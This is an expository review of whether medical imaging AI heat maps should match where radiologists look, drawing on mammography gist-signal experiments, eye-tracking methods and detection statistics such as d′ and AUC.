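# Should a model's attention match where human experts look?

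## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence models for medical imaging learn from large collections of labelled scans to estimate whether a new scan shows disease. Many also produce a heat map, a picture of the parts of the scan that supposedly influenced the estimate. Researchers often judge a model by comparing its heat map with the areas that radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading scans, looked at or outlined. The comparison is attractive because a doctor cannot tell from the estimate alone whether it is well founded or right by luck. Whether the comparison is a fair test depends on how experts see and on what a heat map records.

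Suppose a woman with breast cancer has had a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray taken before she had any symptoms. A model correctly gives the image its highest risk score. A radiologist outlines the tumour with the help of later scans, but the bright patch on the model's heat map lies several centimetres away, over tissue that looks normal to the radiologist. A reviewer has to decide whether to count the result as a success or reject it as a right answer reached for the wrong reason.

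Results of this kind are rare with tumours that radiologists find at screening and fairly common with tumours diagnosed later. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) reviewed mammograms from Norway's breast screening programme that a commercial system had scored 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. For all 126 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the system's marks fell on the tumour in at least one of the two standard views. The team also reviewed 120 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and the marks missed the tumour's site in 27 of them. For 19 of those 27, the reviewing radiologists classed the screening image as a true negative, meaning that they saw no tumour on it even though they knew where the cancer had later appeared.

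The high scores on those images have two possible explanations, and the position of the mark cannot show which is correct. The system may have responded to a sign of risk elsewhere in the breast. Or the scores may have been coincidence, since a system that flags many healthy women will also flag some who happen to fall ill later. False alarms are common. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, note that if a model flags the 5 per cent of mammograms with the highest scores, a little under 90 per cent of the flagged images show no cancer.

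### The overlap test as an inference

A reviewer who rejects the result is applying an overlap test, which judges a model by how far its heat map coincides with expert gaze or with a region that an expert has marked. Written out, the reasoning has three steps:

1. The expert's region holds the evidence that is relevant to the diagnosis.
2. The heat map shows the evidence that the model used.
3. So a mismatch between the two means that the model reasoned badly.

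Current papers mostly infer good reasoning from a good match. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) presents heat maps from a chest X-ray model called CoGaze. On images of a collapsed lung, the heat lay mainly along the edges and at the top of the lung, where escaped air tends to collect. On images of tuberculosis, it lay in the parts of the lung that the disease tends to affect. The paper takes this as a sign that the model works in line with how experts diagnose. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports that the gaze patterns predicted by another model, GazeX, resemble those of individual radiologists about as closely as the radiologists' patterns resemble one another. But predicted gaze is itself an output of the model, so the resemblance shows that GazeX has learned where radiologists look, not whether its findings depend on what is in those places.

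Each of the three steps can fail. The expert's region may leave out some of the relevant evidence. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports that radiologists did better than chance at telling the healthy breast of a cancer patient from the breast of a woman without cancer, although the image contained no lesion to outline. Psychologists use the term "gist signal" for information about abnormality that an expert gets from a brief view of the whole image, whether or not the expert knows where the abnormality is.

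The heat map may misrepresent the model. Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how well it matches the evidence people consider relevant, from its faithfulness, or how well it matches what drives the model's output. An overlap test measures plausibility, so a heat map that covers a tumour can score well even when the output depends on something else in the image.

Even if the expert region were complete and the heat map faithful, a mismatch would show only that the model and the expert used different evidence. Showing that the model's evidence was worse takes a further argument. The model may have used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable link to the condition, or it may have used a real sign that the expert missed. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic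 features in screening mammograms*, examined mammograms taken four years before a cancer diagnosis, choosing women whose earlier images had already received high scores. One model's marks matched the site of the later cancer in 26 of 43 cases. In 10 of those 26, two radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear could find no feature there. An overlap test against regions that radiologists had marked at the time would have counted those 10 as errors.

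### Fixations, regions, heat maps and scores

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point. The eyes move in jumps, about four a second according to Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, and each pause between jumps is a fixation. Sharp vision covers only a small area, but people can detect some things outside it. The useful field of view is the area around a fixation in which an observer can be expected to detect a target. Its size depends on the target and its surroundings, so you can't tell from a list of fixations alone how much of an image someone has examined. To compare gaze with other maps, researchers turn the list into a picture. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, placed a blurred spot at every fixation, gave longer fixations more weight, and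 added the spots together.

A marked region is the box, ellipse or outline that an expert draws to show where a finding is, so it records a conclusion. A gaze record shows everywhere the reader looked while searching, including every place they checked and dismissed. The two can differ greatly. For example, expert readers in *GazeXPErT* (2026), an eye-tracking dataset of whole-body cancer scans, spent less than 8 per cent of their time looking at tumours. Researchers sometimes use one to evaluate the other, as in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (2026), which checks gaze maps against ellipses that radiologists drew on the same X-rays.

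A heat map gives each part of an image a score for its supposed influence on a model's output. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a commercial mammography product, reports a risk between 0 and 100 per cent for each breast and adds heat-map marks once the risk reaches 10 per cent. Much research uses Grad-CAM, which combines the network's last set of spatial feature maps and gives more weight to the ones the output is most sensitive to. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues expected such maps to differ from a radiologist's gaze even when nothing has gone wrong, because radiologists look at many places to rule things out, while Grad-CAM should highlight the places where a change would alter the output most.

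Two numbers measure how well a reader or a model separates abnormal images from normal ones. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") compares the rate of hits (abnormal images called abnormal) with the rate of false alarms (normal images called abnormal), and a d′ of 0 is chance. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a random abnormal image is rated more abnormal than a random normal one, and 0.5 is chance. A reader who calls 69 of 100 abnormal mammograms abnormal, and 31 of 100 normal ones, has a d′ of about 1 and, on the usual assumption of bell-shaped ratings, an AUC of about 0.76. *The first moments of medical image perception* (Wolfe, Evans and Drew, 2018) puts radiologists' d′ in ordinary screening, with no time limit, at roughly 2.9.

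Researchers can also use AUC to score a heat map against gaze. Here it measures how often a spot where radiologists looked has a higher heat value than a spot chosen at random, so it is not interchangeable with the AUC for detecting abnormalities. One network that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.77 for detecting chest abnormalities. Its best heat map had an AUC of 0.70 for predicting where radiologists looked, before any correction for their habit of looking at the middle of the chest.

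### Two kinds of experiment

People often conflate two kinds of experiment with different results when they summarize the human evidence by saying that eye tracking shows experts detecting cancer without knowing where it is.

The claim that radiologists can detect an abnormality without locating it rests mainly on brief-exposure experiments, which need no eye tracker and show an image for a fraction of a second before asking for a judgement. Evans and colleagues showed radiologists each mammogram for half a second, asked them to click on the most likely site of an abnormality on an empty outline of the breast, and then had them rate how abnormal the image had been. The ratings were better than chance, but the clicks were not. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, dispute the conclusion that the radiologists had no idea where the abnormality was. A click just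 outside the lesion counts as a miss even though it gives some information about location, and a failure to beat chance is weak evidence that no such information exists.

Eye tracking has also shown that experts often reach the lesion very fast. *Using Gaze-tracking Data and Mixture Distribution Analysis to Support a Holistic Model* (Kundel, Nodine and colleagues, 2008) used 400 recordings from three institutions to estimate that about 57 per cent of the cancers had a 95 per cent chance of attracting a fixation within the first second. Experts who look almost straight at a tumour must have had some guidance about where to look.

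The confusion is understandable, because both findings support the view that experts take in much of an image at once. Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, review them as evidence for a single account. The findings differ on location, but they need not conflict. The same first look could yield a place to inspect on one image and only a general impression of abnormality on another, and Evans and colleagues deliberately chose subtle lesions. The difference matters for the overlap test. If an expert's early impression always came with a location, a region drawn around that location might capture most of what the expert used. But if part of the impression has no location, neither an outline nor a gaze record can capture all of it.

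### Three senses of "attention"

Psychologists and engineers use the word "attention" for different things. In everyday talk about gaze, it means where the eyes point. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) calls this overt attention and distinguishes it from covert attention, in which the mind favours one part of the scene while the eyes stay still. In a typical covert attention experiment, volunteers keep their eyes on a central point while a cue marks where a target will probably appear. They do worse when the target appears somewhere else.

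People can therefore process more than they look at directly. When people search for one letter among many, Wolfe and colleagues note, their eyes can land on only three or four letters a second, yet they can process 20 to 40 a second if the letters are large enough. People can also look directly at something without noticing it. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to search for small growths. Twenty of them failed to notice the gorilla, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. Radiologists also miss the targets they are searching for in this way. When Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 17 radiologists looking for masses in mammograms, the radiologists had looked for more than half a second at half of the masses they missed.

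Attention in a neural network is a calculation in which the network computes weights and multiplies parts of its internal representation by them, so that some parts count for more in the next stage. Engineers took the name from psychology, but the weights do not represent eye movements. Nor do they directly measure influence on the final output, because a large weight on one patch of an image has little effect if later stages discard the information from that patch. A Grad-CAM heat map is a different calculation, which researchers can run on a network with or without attention weights, but *Seeing Like Radiologists* calls its Grad-CAM pictures attention maps. When a paper reports that a model's attention matches a radiologist's, it may be comparing a map of supposed influence with a record of where the radiologist's eyes pointed, and neither shows what the radiologist took from the image.

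## What radiologists detect in a half-second glimpse

Radiologists sometimes report that a scan "looks bad" before they have found anything wrong with it. In 1975 Kundel and Nodine showed experts ten normal and ten abnormal chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds each, which is too short to search the image. Wolfe and colleagues report that the experts classified 70 per cent of the films correctly, and nearly all of them with unlimited viewing time. If the mistakes fell evenly on normal and abnormal films, 70 per cent correct is a d′ of about 1. A 1981 follow-up varied the exposure time for X-rays with lung nodules (small round growths). Most of the experts' success came within the first 250 milliseconds, but detection of the faintest nodules levelled off at 40 per cent after half a second.

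Kundel and Nodine concluded that the first look guides the search. On their account, an expert compares the image with a mental picture of normal anatomy, then looks at whatever deviates from it. This only works if the expert gets some information about location from the first look.

In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Karla Evans and her team showed 55 radiologists pairs of mammograms, half of them with a subtle abnormality, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, according to Wolfe and colleagues. Carrigan and colleagues put the radiologists' sensitivity (d′, where 0 is chance) at about 0.7 for the shortest exposure and about 1 for the longest. People without medical training did no better than chance. But the radiologists could not say where the abnormality was, and those who felt sure that something was wrong located it no better than those who did not.

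Evans proposed that the radiologists were picking up a statistical property of the whole image, from which they could tell that a search was worthwhile but not where to start. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, explain the difference with everyday scenes. After a glance at a kitchen, you know where to look for the toaster, but after a glance at a bookshelf, you know only whether it holds textbooks or paperbacks, not where to find a particular title.

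### Four experiments on the source of the signal

Evans and colleagues then tried to find out what in the image the radiologists were responding to. They recruited 49 breast specialists for four experiments and showed every image for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate fixations. The images came from 120 pairs of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The team left out obvious cancers and calcifications (bright specks of calcium) because detecting them quickly would prove little. The remaining cancers were subtle masses and architectural distortions, in which the tissue bends abnormally without forming a distinct lump.

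The table gives the d′ for telling each kind of image from equivalent images of women without cancer.

| What the radiologists saw | d′ |
|---|---|
| Both breasts of a woman with cancer in one of them | 1.14 |
| A breast with cancer, paired with a healthy woman's breast | 0.66 |
| A breast with cancer, paired with the healthy breast of another cancer patient | 0.40 |
| A single breast with cancer | 1.16 |
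| The healthy breast of a cancer patient, alone | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, unaltered image (new group of readers) | 1.06 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse pattern only | 0.26 |
| A small patch containing the lesion | 1.47 |
| A lesion-free patch from the same breast | 0.33 |
| A lesion-free patch from the opposite breast | 0.40 |

Symmetry between a woman's two breasts may help radiologists spot abnormal images, but they did not need it. The two breasts normally look alike, and a difference between them can be a sign of disease. Yet the radiologists still beat chance when the team paired breasts from different women, which removed the natural symmetry from normal and abnormal images alike. They also did as well with one breast as with a matching pair.

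The d′ was lower for pairs in which both breasts came from cancer patients than for pairs in which one came from a healthy woman (0.40 against 0.66), although the difference was not statistically significant. If both breasts of a cancer patient carry the signal, the first kind of pair should have been easier to recognise.

Radiologists scored a d′ of 0.59 when they saw only the healthy breasts of cancer patients. This is the clearest evidence for a signal away from the tumour, because the images contained no tumour for them to glimpse by luck.

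The next experiment filtered the images to keep either the fine detail, such as thin lines, or the coarse pattern of broad light and dark patches. Nine radiologists did about as well with only the fine detail as with the full image, but little better than chance with only the coarse pattern. This was surprising because people usually take in the coarse layout of an ordinary scene first. Evans and colleagues suggest that the radiologists respond to the texture of the tissue, perhaps to something related to the thin lines that radiate from some tumours.

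Finally, the team cut the mammograms into square patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. Patches with the lesion in the middle were the easiest to classify. But the radiologists also beat chance on patches without the lesion, which contained only tissue that an outline around the tumour would leave out. They did about equally well whether these patches came from the affected breast or the opposite one.

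In the three experiments with whole breasts, the team also compared the radiologists' clicks on the likely site with random clicks. The score expected from random clicks is the share of the breast inside the target region, which averaged 18, 6 and 16 per cent respectively. With matching pairs in the first experiment, 21 per cent of clicks hit the target, which was not reliably better than the 18 per cent expected by chance. No other condition gave a score reliably above chance either.

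### Could it be breast density?

Dense breasts contain more fibrous and glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram. Density raises the risk of cancer and is easy to notice, so a radiologist could beat chance simply by calling dense breasts abnormal.

To check whether density alone could explain the radiologists' scores, two radiologists on the team rated the density of every image on a four-point scale. The team then calculated the d′ of an imaginary reader who called the denser images abnormal. For matching pairs, this reader would score 0.18, far below the radiologists' 1.14. For the mismatched pairs, it would score 0.47 and 0.34, and the radiologists' 0.66 and 0.40 were not significantly better. The radiologists' score for single healthy breasts of cancer patients was also about what density alone would produce.

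The radiologists may still have used density, but their ratings suggest they didn't. The correlation between rated abnormality and rated density was 0.02 for the pairs and −0.02 for the opposite breasts. The two people who rated density agreed only moderately, which would weaken a real correlation but would hardly reduce a strong one to zero. Evans and colleagues concede that a larger experiment, with the same observers judging both density and abnormality, might still find a link.

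Two of the other experiments also provide evidence against density as the explanation. Density should be visible in the coarse pattern of an image, yet performance fell sharply when radiologists saw only that pattern. In the small patches, density ratings did not predict which women had cancer (AUC between 0.47 and 0.49), but the radiologists still did better than chance.

Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, included mammograms taken two to three years before a woman developed visible cancer. By chance, these were less dense than the normal mammograms used for comparison. Observers without medical training rated the pre-cancer images as more normal than the normal ones, as you'd expect from people judging by density. Radiologists rated them as more abnormal, so whatever they were using outweighed the misleading difference in density.

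### Adding up weak signals

A d′ of 0.33 to 0.40 for a patch is small, but Evans and colleagues argue that it is enough to explain how well radiologists do with a whole breast, if they combine information from all of it.

Suppose that each patch provides a piece of evidence in the form of a number. Among women without cancer the number averages 0, among women with cancer it averages d′, and in both groups it varies with a standard deviation of 1. Now add the numbers from *n* independent patches. The difference between the two groups grows to *n* × d′. The standard deviation of the sum grows only to √*n*, because random highs and lows partly cancel. So for the whole breast:

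d′(whole) = (*n* × d′) / √*n* = √*n* × d′

For eight patches, the patch d′ is multiplied by √8, or about 2.83. A patch d′ of 0.33 therefore gives 0.93 for the whole breast, and 0.40 gives 1.13. The paper rounds this range to 0.9 to 1.2. The radiologists' d′ for unaltered images ranged from 1.06 to 1.16, so a weak signal spread over the whole breast would, in principle, be enough to produce their performance.

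The comparison favors the whole-breast scores, because those breasts contained a lesion and the patches used in the calculation did not. The opposite breast allows a fairer check, since neither the patches nor the whole image contained a lesion. There, the sum predicts a d′ of 1.13, but the radiologists scored only 0.59, about what two independent patches would provide.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may arise because the patches are not independent. Tissue from one part of a breast resembles tissue from another, so each new patch partly repeats what the last one showed. An average correlation of about 0.4 between patches would account for it. Another possibility is that radiologists cannot take in every part of a breast equally well in half a second. In either case, the signal is present in many places, but looking at more of them adds less than the simple sum implies.

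### Mammograms from before the cancer was visible

If the opposite breast looks abnormal, the tumour is unlikely to be the direct cause. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be seeing signs of a woman's underlying risk, since her genes influence the tissue in both breasts. If so, the signal might be present before any tumour is visible.

Brennan and colleagues tested this with 23 breast radiologists and breast physicians from Australia and New Zealand. Each reader viewed 200 images of single breasts, each for half a second, and rated how abnormal each one looked. The images fell into five classes of 40. One class contained normal images from women who were still free of cancer two years later. The table shows how well readers separated each of the other four classes from the normal images.

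| Class of image | Median AUC | Lowest and highest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.813 | 0.654 to 0.918 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.648 | 0.476 to 0.746 |
| Healthy breast opposite a cancer | 0.642 | 0.479 to 0.729 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with no visible sign | 0.555 | 0.450 to 0.674 |

The medians come from the paper's list of individual readers. The paper's text gives the two middle figures in the opposite order, but they are so close that the order hardly matters.

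The result for the opposite breast usefully replicates the finding by Evans and colleagues. On the usual assumption of bell-shaped ratings, their d′ of 0.59 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, close to the 0.642 found here with different readers and images. The replication was not fully independent, because Evans and Wolfe co-wrote both papers.

The signal is much weaker in the earlier images with no visible sign. An AUC of 0.555 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2. Twenty of Brennan's 23 readers scored above chance (0.5), and the group result was statistically significant. Wolfe and colleagues report the same d′ for nine British radiologists who viewed mammograms taken three years before diagnosis.

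A few odd-looking images could produce an effect this small. Brennan and colleagues removed the two images with the highest ratings, and the group result held. They then averaged the ratings of the two best readers, whose combined AUC was 0.71. The difference from normal images stayed significant until they had removed ten of the 40 images. This suggests that the effect does not depend on one or two images, but the second check is weaker evidence because choosing the two best of 23 readers also selects for luck with these particular images.

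The same two readers' ratings provide the evidence that the signal does not come from a particular spot in the image. If the ratings depended on spotting a lesion, the readers should have rated images with large or central lesions as more abnormal. Brennan and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the ratings and the lesion's size, type or distance from the centre of the screen. With 40 images in each class, the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

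### The dispute over detection without location

To test whether readers detect a mass without knowing where it is, Carrigan and colleagues showed 12 experienced readers 160 images of single breasts, each for either a quarter of a second or a full second. Half the images contained one distinct mass. The images were also split evenly between dense breasts, in which a mass is hard to see, and fatty breasts, in which it stands out. Readers reported whether there was a mass and then clicked on the exact spot.

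After a quarter of a second, d′ was 2.39 in fatty breasts, close to what radiologists achieve when they have plenty of time, and 0.44 in dense breasts. Readers correctly reported the mass and clicked inside it 35 per cent of the time in fatty breasts and 11 per cent in dense ones. After a full second, these rates rose to 55 and 24 per cent. All four rates were reliably above the 4.4 per cent expected from random clicks.

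Many of the remaining clicks were near misses. When the team accepted clicks within a margin around the mass, the score for dense breasts after a quarter of a second rose from 11 to 20 per cent, while the score expected by chance rose only to 9.1 per cent. Other clicks went to features that merely looked suspicious. On one image, a prominent lymph node seems to have drawn clicks from four readers. A reader who reports a mass because of a lymph node gets credit for detecting the real mass but appears unable to locate it.

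### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some correct answers are also lucky guesses. A reader who sees nothing may say "mass", be right, and then click in the wrong place. To estimate how often this happens, Carrigan and colleagues imagined a reader who detects a mass only by seeing where it is and otherwise guesses.

Let *A* be the number of images with a mass and *S* the number of masses the reader really sees. *P* is the share of normal images on which the reader reports a mass, which shows how often the reader guesses "mass" after seeing nothing. The total number of correct reports, *Y*, is then:

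*Y* = *S* + *P*(*A* − *S*)

The second term is the number of lucky guesses. Solving for *S* and substituting gives:

lucky guesses = *P*(*A* − *Y*) / (1 − *P*)

Multiplying this by *Q*, the chance that a random click misses the mass, gives the number of trials in which a reader who can't detect a mass without locating it would still appear to have done so.

A reader might report a mass in 11 of 20 images that contain one, but also in a quarter of normal images. According to the formula, the reader saw eight of the masses, missed the other 12, and guessed correctly on a quarter of those, which makes three lucky guesses. A random click misses the mass about 91 per cent of the time even with the wider margin, so between two and three of those trials would look like detection without location.

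For dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more of these trials than the imaginary reader would produce. For fatty breasts, there may have been slightly more, but the numbers were too small for a statistical test.

One reason for caution about this result is that the formula printed in the paper has (*Y* − *PA*) where the derivation above has *P*(*A* − *Y*). The printed version counts the masses the reader really saw instead of the lucky guesses. In the example it would predict about seven trials instead of fewer than three, which could hide a real ability to detect a mass without locating it. If the team used the formula as printed, the comparison does not support their conclusion.

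The other problem is the assumption that a reader either sees a mass completely or sees nothing. In the theory behind d′, evidence comes in degrees, so a reader can have a weak impression that something is wrong. Treating every report without a location as a guess largely excludes the kind of impression that Evans and colleagues propose.

Neither problem affects the main finding, that readers located masses better than chance after a quarter of a second. When readers detect a distinct mass, they usually seem to have some information about its location.

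### How both results could be right

The two teams used different kinds of lesion. Carrigan and colleagues chose images with a single mass, which has a definite location, and the masses averaged 27 millimetres across. Evans and colleagues used lesions that averaged 18 millimetres and included architectural distortions, which often have no clear edge. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that radiologists may detect an abnormality without locating it when the image contains little information about location. They also note that their readers may have been more experienced.

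Carrigan and colleagues' criticism does not apply to the results for opposite breasts and lesion-free patches, because those images contain no mass to locate. They accept that these results bear on the idea of a global signal, but not on whether people can detect a mass without locating it.

The type of finding therefore matters for the overlap test. A box may cover more of what an expert picks up at first sight when the finding is a distinct mass than when it is a diffuse distortion.

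An experiment could settle the dispute by showing the same readers obvious masses, subtle masses and diffuse changes, and scoring each click by its distance from the target. Carrigan and colleagues proposed a study along these lines. The closest thing to new evidence is *Gist processing in digital breast tomosynthesis* (Wu, D'Ardenne and colleagues, 2019), which tested radiologists on a different type of scan that shows the breast as a stack of thin slices. The radiologists did better than chance even on images where they failed to mark the right place. A signal without location would produce this pattern, but so would near misses and clicks on lookalikes.

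### From the laboratory to ordinary reading

Radiologists take longer than half a second to diagnose cancer, so a signal present only in brief glimpses would have little to do with their work. Raat and colleagues compared 16 radiologists who saw images for half a second with 11 others who had unlimited time but were asked for their first impression. The second group took about five and a half seconds per image. Their d′ was somewhat higher, but their AUC was not reliably different. The signal therefore persisted with longer viewing but did not become much stronger. The study could easily have missed a small effect of time, because the two conditions used different readers and one group saw pairs of breasts while the other saw single ones.

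It is harder to say whether the first impression affects a radiologist's final decision. Brennan and colleagues point out that under current practice, a radiologist who has a bad feeling about an image but finds nothing on closer inspection will report it as normal. But they also cite studies of women whom radiologists recalled for more tests that found no cancer. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who were not recalled. Some of those recalls may have started with a general impression. But a radiologist can also recall a woman because of a specific feature that turns out to be harmless, so the figures don't measure how much the impression contributed.

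The experiments show that experts can get information from tissue outside any region they would mark, but not that they rely on it when they make a diagnosis. An overlap test that compares a model's heat map against only the regions experts mark may therefore fairly reflect the reasons a radiologist would give, and still miss evidence that the model could legitimately use.

The signal is also too weak to be very useful alone. Half or more of the images in the experiments came from women who had cancer or would develop it, compared with about 3 in 1,000 in screening, according to Evans and colleagues. If a reader with a d′ of 1 flagged 69 per cent of women with cancer and 31 per cent of those without, the chance of cancer among flagged women would be a little under 7 in 1,000. With a d′ of 0.2, as for images taken years before diagnosis, it would be only about 3.5 in 1,000.

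Readers also differ widely. In Brennan's study, the best reader separated visible cancers from normal images with an AUC of 0.918 after half a second, while the weakest managed 0.654. Readers who did well on one class of image tended to do well on the others, which Brennan and colleagues take as a sign of a general ability linked to expertise. Part of that pattern comes from the study's design, though. All four comparisons used the same 40 normal images, so a reader who misjudged those images would score badly on every comparison.

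Other studies disagree about the role of expertise. Evans, Kulpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, studied images taken three years before localised signs of cancer were visible. According to HospiMedica's *Radiologists Can Detect Cancer Gist Signal in Breast Images*, they linked the ability to detect cancer from a glimpse with the number of mammograms a radiologist had read within a year. *Expert radiologist performance does not appear to impact upon their capability* (2020) tested 19 radiologists and concluded that being better at normal reading did not make them better at judging a glimpse.

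Some training is necessary, since untrained people in these experiments generally did no better than chance, but it need not take years. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 people with no medical background nine training sessions. After each mammogram, the researchers told the trainees only its category and never showed them where to look. Twelve of the 15 got better at judging half-second views of every type of abnormal image, including those with no visible lesion. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a similar result for 20 novices who learned to judge microscope images of tissue. Their performance seemed to draw on several separate signals, some related to how quickly a person had learned what normal tissue looks like.

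## What eye tracking records and what it misses

Radiologists had little or no time to look around the image in the brief-exposure experiments, but in ordinary reading they have plenty, and an eye tracker can record where they look. Some engineers treat the recording as a trace of the radiologist's reasoning. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, for example, interprets the gaze patterns that several radiologists share as a sign of the knowledge they implicitly rely on.

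People have little idea where they have looked, so asking the radiologists would not work well. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which volunteers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had stopped. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where another person would have looked. An eye tracker therefore supplies information that the radiologists can't. It is harder to work out what they learned from each place, and whether they learned anything from places where their eyes never stopped.

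### From camera samples to a gaze map

*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how eye tracking was used to record the gaze of five chest radiologists. A camera below the screen filmed one of each radiologist's eyes while they dictated reports on X-rays. To calibrate the tracker beforehand, each radiologist looked at 13 targets in known positions. The software recorded where the pupil and cornea appeared in the camera's image for each target, and interpolated for the positions in between. The tracker could then estimate the point of gaze 1,000 times a second.

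Software then sorts these samples, mainly by eye speed, into blinks, fixations and saccades, which are the fast jumps between fixations. In REFLACX, the speed limit for a fixation was 35 degrees of visual angle per second, where one degree is about 12 millimetres on the screen at the radiologists' viewing distance. Consecutive samples below this limit became a single fixation with a position and a duration.

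The settings differ between studies, so the same eye movements could produce slightly different lists of fixations. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) sampled eye position 250 times a second, set the speed limit at 40 degrees per second, and ignored pauses shorter than 50 milliseconds.

The recorded positions are also approximate. For most of the REFLACX recordings, the team accepted a calibration if the error averaged less than 0.6 degrees (about 7 millimetres on the screen) and never exceeded 1.5 degrees (about 18 millimetres). An error of that size hardly matters for a large shadow in the lung, but it could shift a fixation from a small nodule to the rib beside it. Zooming in helps, since the same error then covers less of the image. Some recordings fail altogether, and Wolfe and colleagues had to discard the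 data from seven of their 24 readers.

To turn the list of fixations into a gaze map, researchers usually blur each one and add up the results. If fixation *i* is at position *f*ᵢ and lasts for time *t*ᵢ, the value of the map at position *x* is:

*G*(*x*) = Σ *t*ᵢ × exp(−|*x* − *f*ᵢ|² / 2σ²)

The blur allows for tracker error and for people seeing more than a single point, but the researcher chooses its width, σ. A fixation's contribution falls to 61 per cent of its peak at a distance of σ and to 14 per cent at 2σ. If a reader's eyes stop 2 degrees from a mass, the mass gets 14 per cent of the peak value when σ is 1 degree and 61 per cent when σ is 2 degrees. Neither number measures whether the reader noticed the mass.

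Adding up the fixations also discards their number and order. Three looks of 200 milliseconds at one spot produce the same map as one look of 600 milliseconds, and the map is the same whether the expert looked there at the start of the reading or the end.

To make a map for a single finding, the researcher also has to decide which fixations belong to it. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* tested several rules based on when the radiologist named the finding aloud. Some rules counted every fixation from the start of the recording, while others started at the previous sentence or a few seconds before the mention. A longer window is more likely to include the moment the radiologist first noticed the finding, but it may also include places the radiologist checked for other reasons.

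### Cancers that draw the eyes within a second

A gaze map discards timing, which can reveal something about how experts search. In their 400 recordings of mammogram readers, Kundel and colleagues measured how long each reader took to first look at the cancer, and modelled the times as a mixture of two bell curves, one early and one late. About 57 per cent of the cancers were in the early group, and these were likely to draw the reader's eyes within the first second. Readers took between 1 and 15 seconds to look at the rest.

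Readers were also more likely to report the cancers they had looked at early. They correctly reported 63% of those cancers and 52% of the rest. Thirteen of the 19 readers showed this pattern.

A reader makes about four eye movements a second, and one who inspected the breast piece by piece would seldom reach the cancer within the first few fixations. Kundel and colleagues infer that experts detect the cancer by analysing the whole image at once, before they start to scan it. They suggest that with expertise, people shift from scanning until they find something to detecting it first and scanning afterwards.

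This kind of global analysis supplies a location. The reader notices something suspicious in peripheral vision, their eyes jump to it, and the spot appears on the gaze map. An impression that the breast as a whole looks abnormal doesn't direct the eyes anywhere in particular, so it may leave no trace in the recording. Wu and Wolfe treat the two as separate parts of the same early stage. *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* (2023) builds a similar distinction into a mathematical model, in which local evidence is all-or-nothing and global evidence comes in degrees.

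Early fixation is weaker evidence of early detection than Kundel and colleagues suggest. With a true-positive fraction of 0.63, readers failed to report 37 per cent of the cancers they looked at early. They may have looked there only because a bright or irregular patch deserved a closer look. Wu and Wolfe point out that simple features can guide the eyes in this way. A lung nodule is small, white and round, so a reader's eyes will tend to go to anything with those features.

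Early fixation may also depend on how obvious the cancer is. An obvious cancer is easier to find and recognise, which could explain the higher true-positive fraction even if looking early has no benefit of its own. In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks due to Dependencies on Signal and Background Spatial Frequencies*, six observers were slower to look at a simulated lesion when the breast around it was denser. Sheridan and Reingold add that experts may reach lesions quickly because they know where lesions usually occur.

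The 57 per cent figure does not hold for other kinds of scan. In Donovan and Litchfield's 2013 study of chest X-rays, readers looked at only 33 per cent of the cancers within one second and 56 per cent within two.

### A first glimpse that did not help

A radiologist reading a scan can normally see all of it, at least dimly, the whole time. This makes it difficult to tell from a recording whether the first glimpse guided the eyes or whether peripheral vision kept guiding them throughout. Litchfield and Donovan (2016), in *Worth a quick look?*, separated the two by first showing people either an image or a meaningless pattern of dots for a quarter of a second. People then searched the image through a small window that followed their gaze and showed only what was within 2.5 degrees of it.

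The method worked with photographs of everyday scenes. When 14 consultant radiologists and 14 psychology students searched for named objects, the glimpse brought the radiologists' eyes to the object an average of 1.3 seconds sooner and the students' 1.6 seconds sooner.

The same people then searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. Overall, the radiologists found 70 per cent of the nodules and the students 46 per cent, but the glimpse made no difference to the radiologists' accuracy. They looked at the nodule about three-quarters of a second sooner after a glimpse, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The students did worse after a glimpse because they mistook more normal features for nodules.

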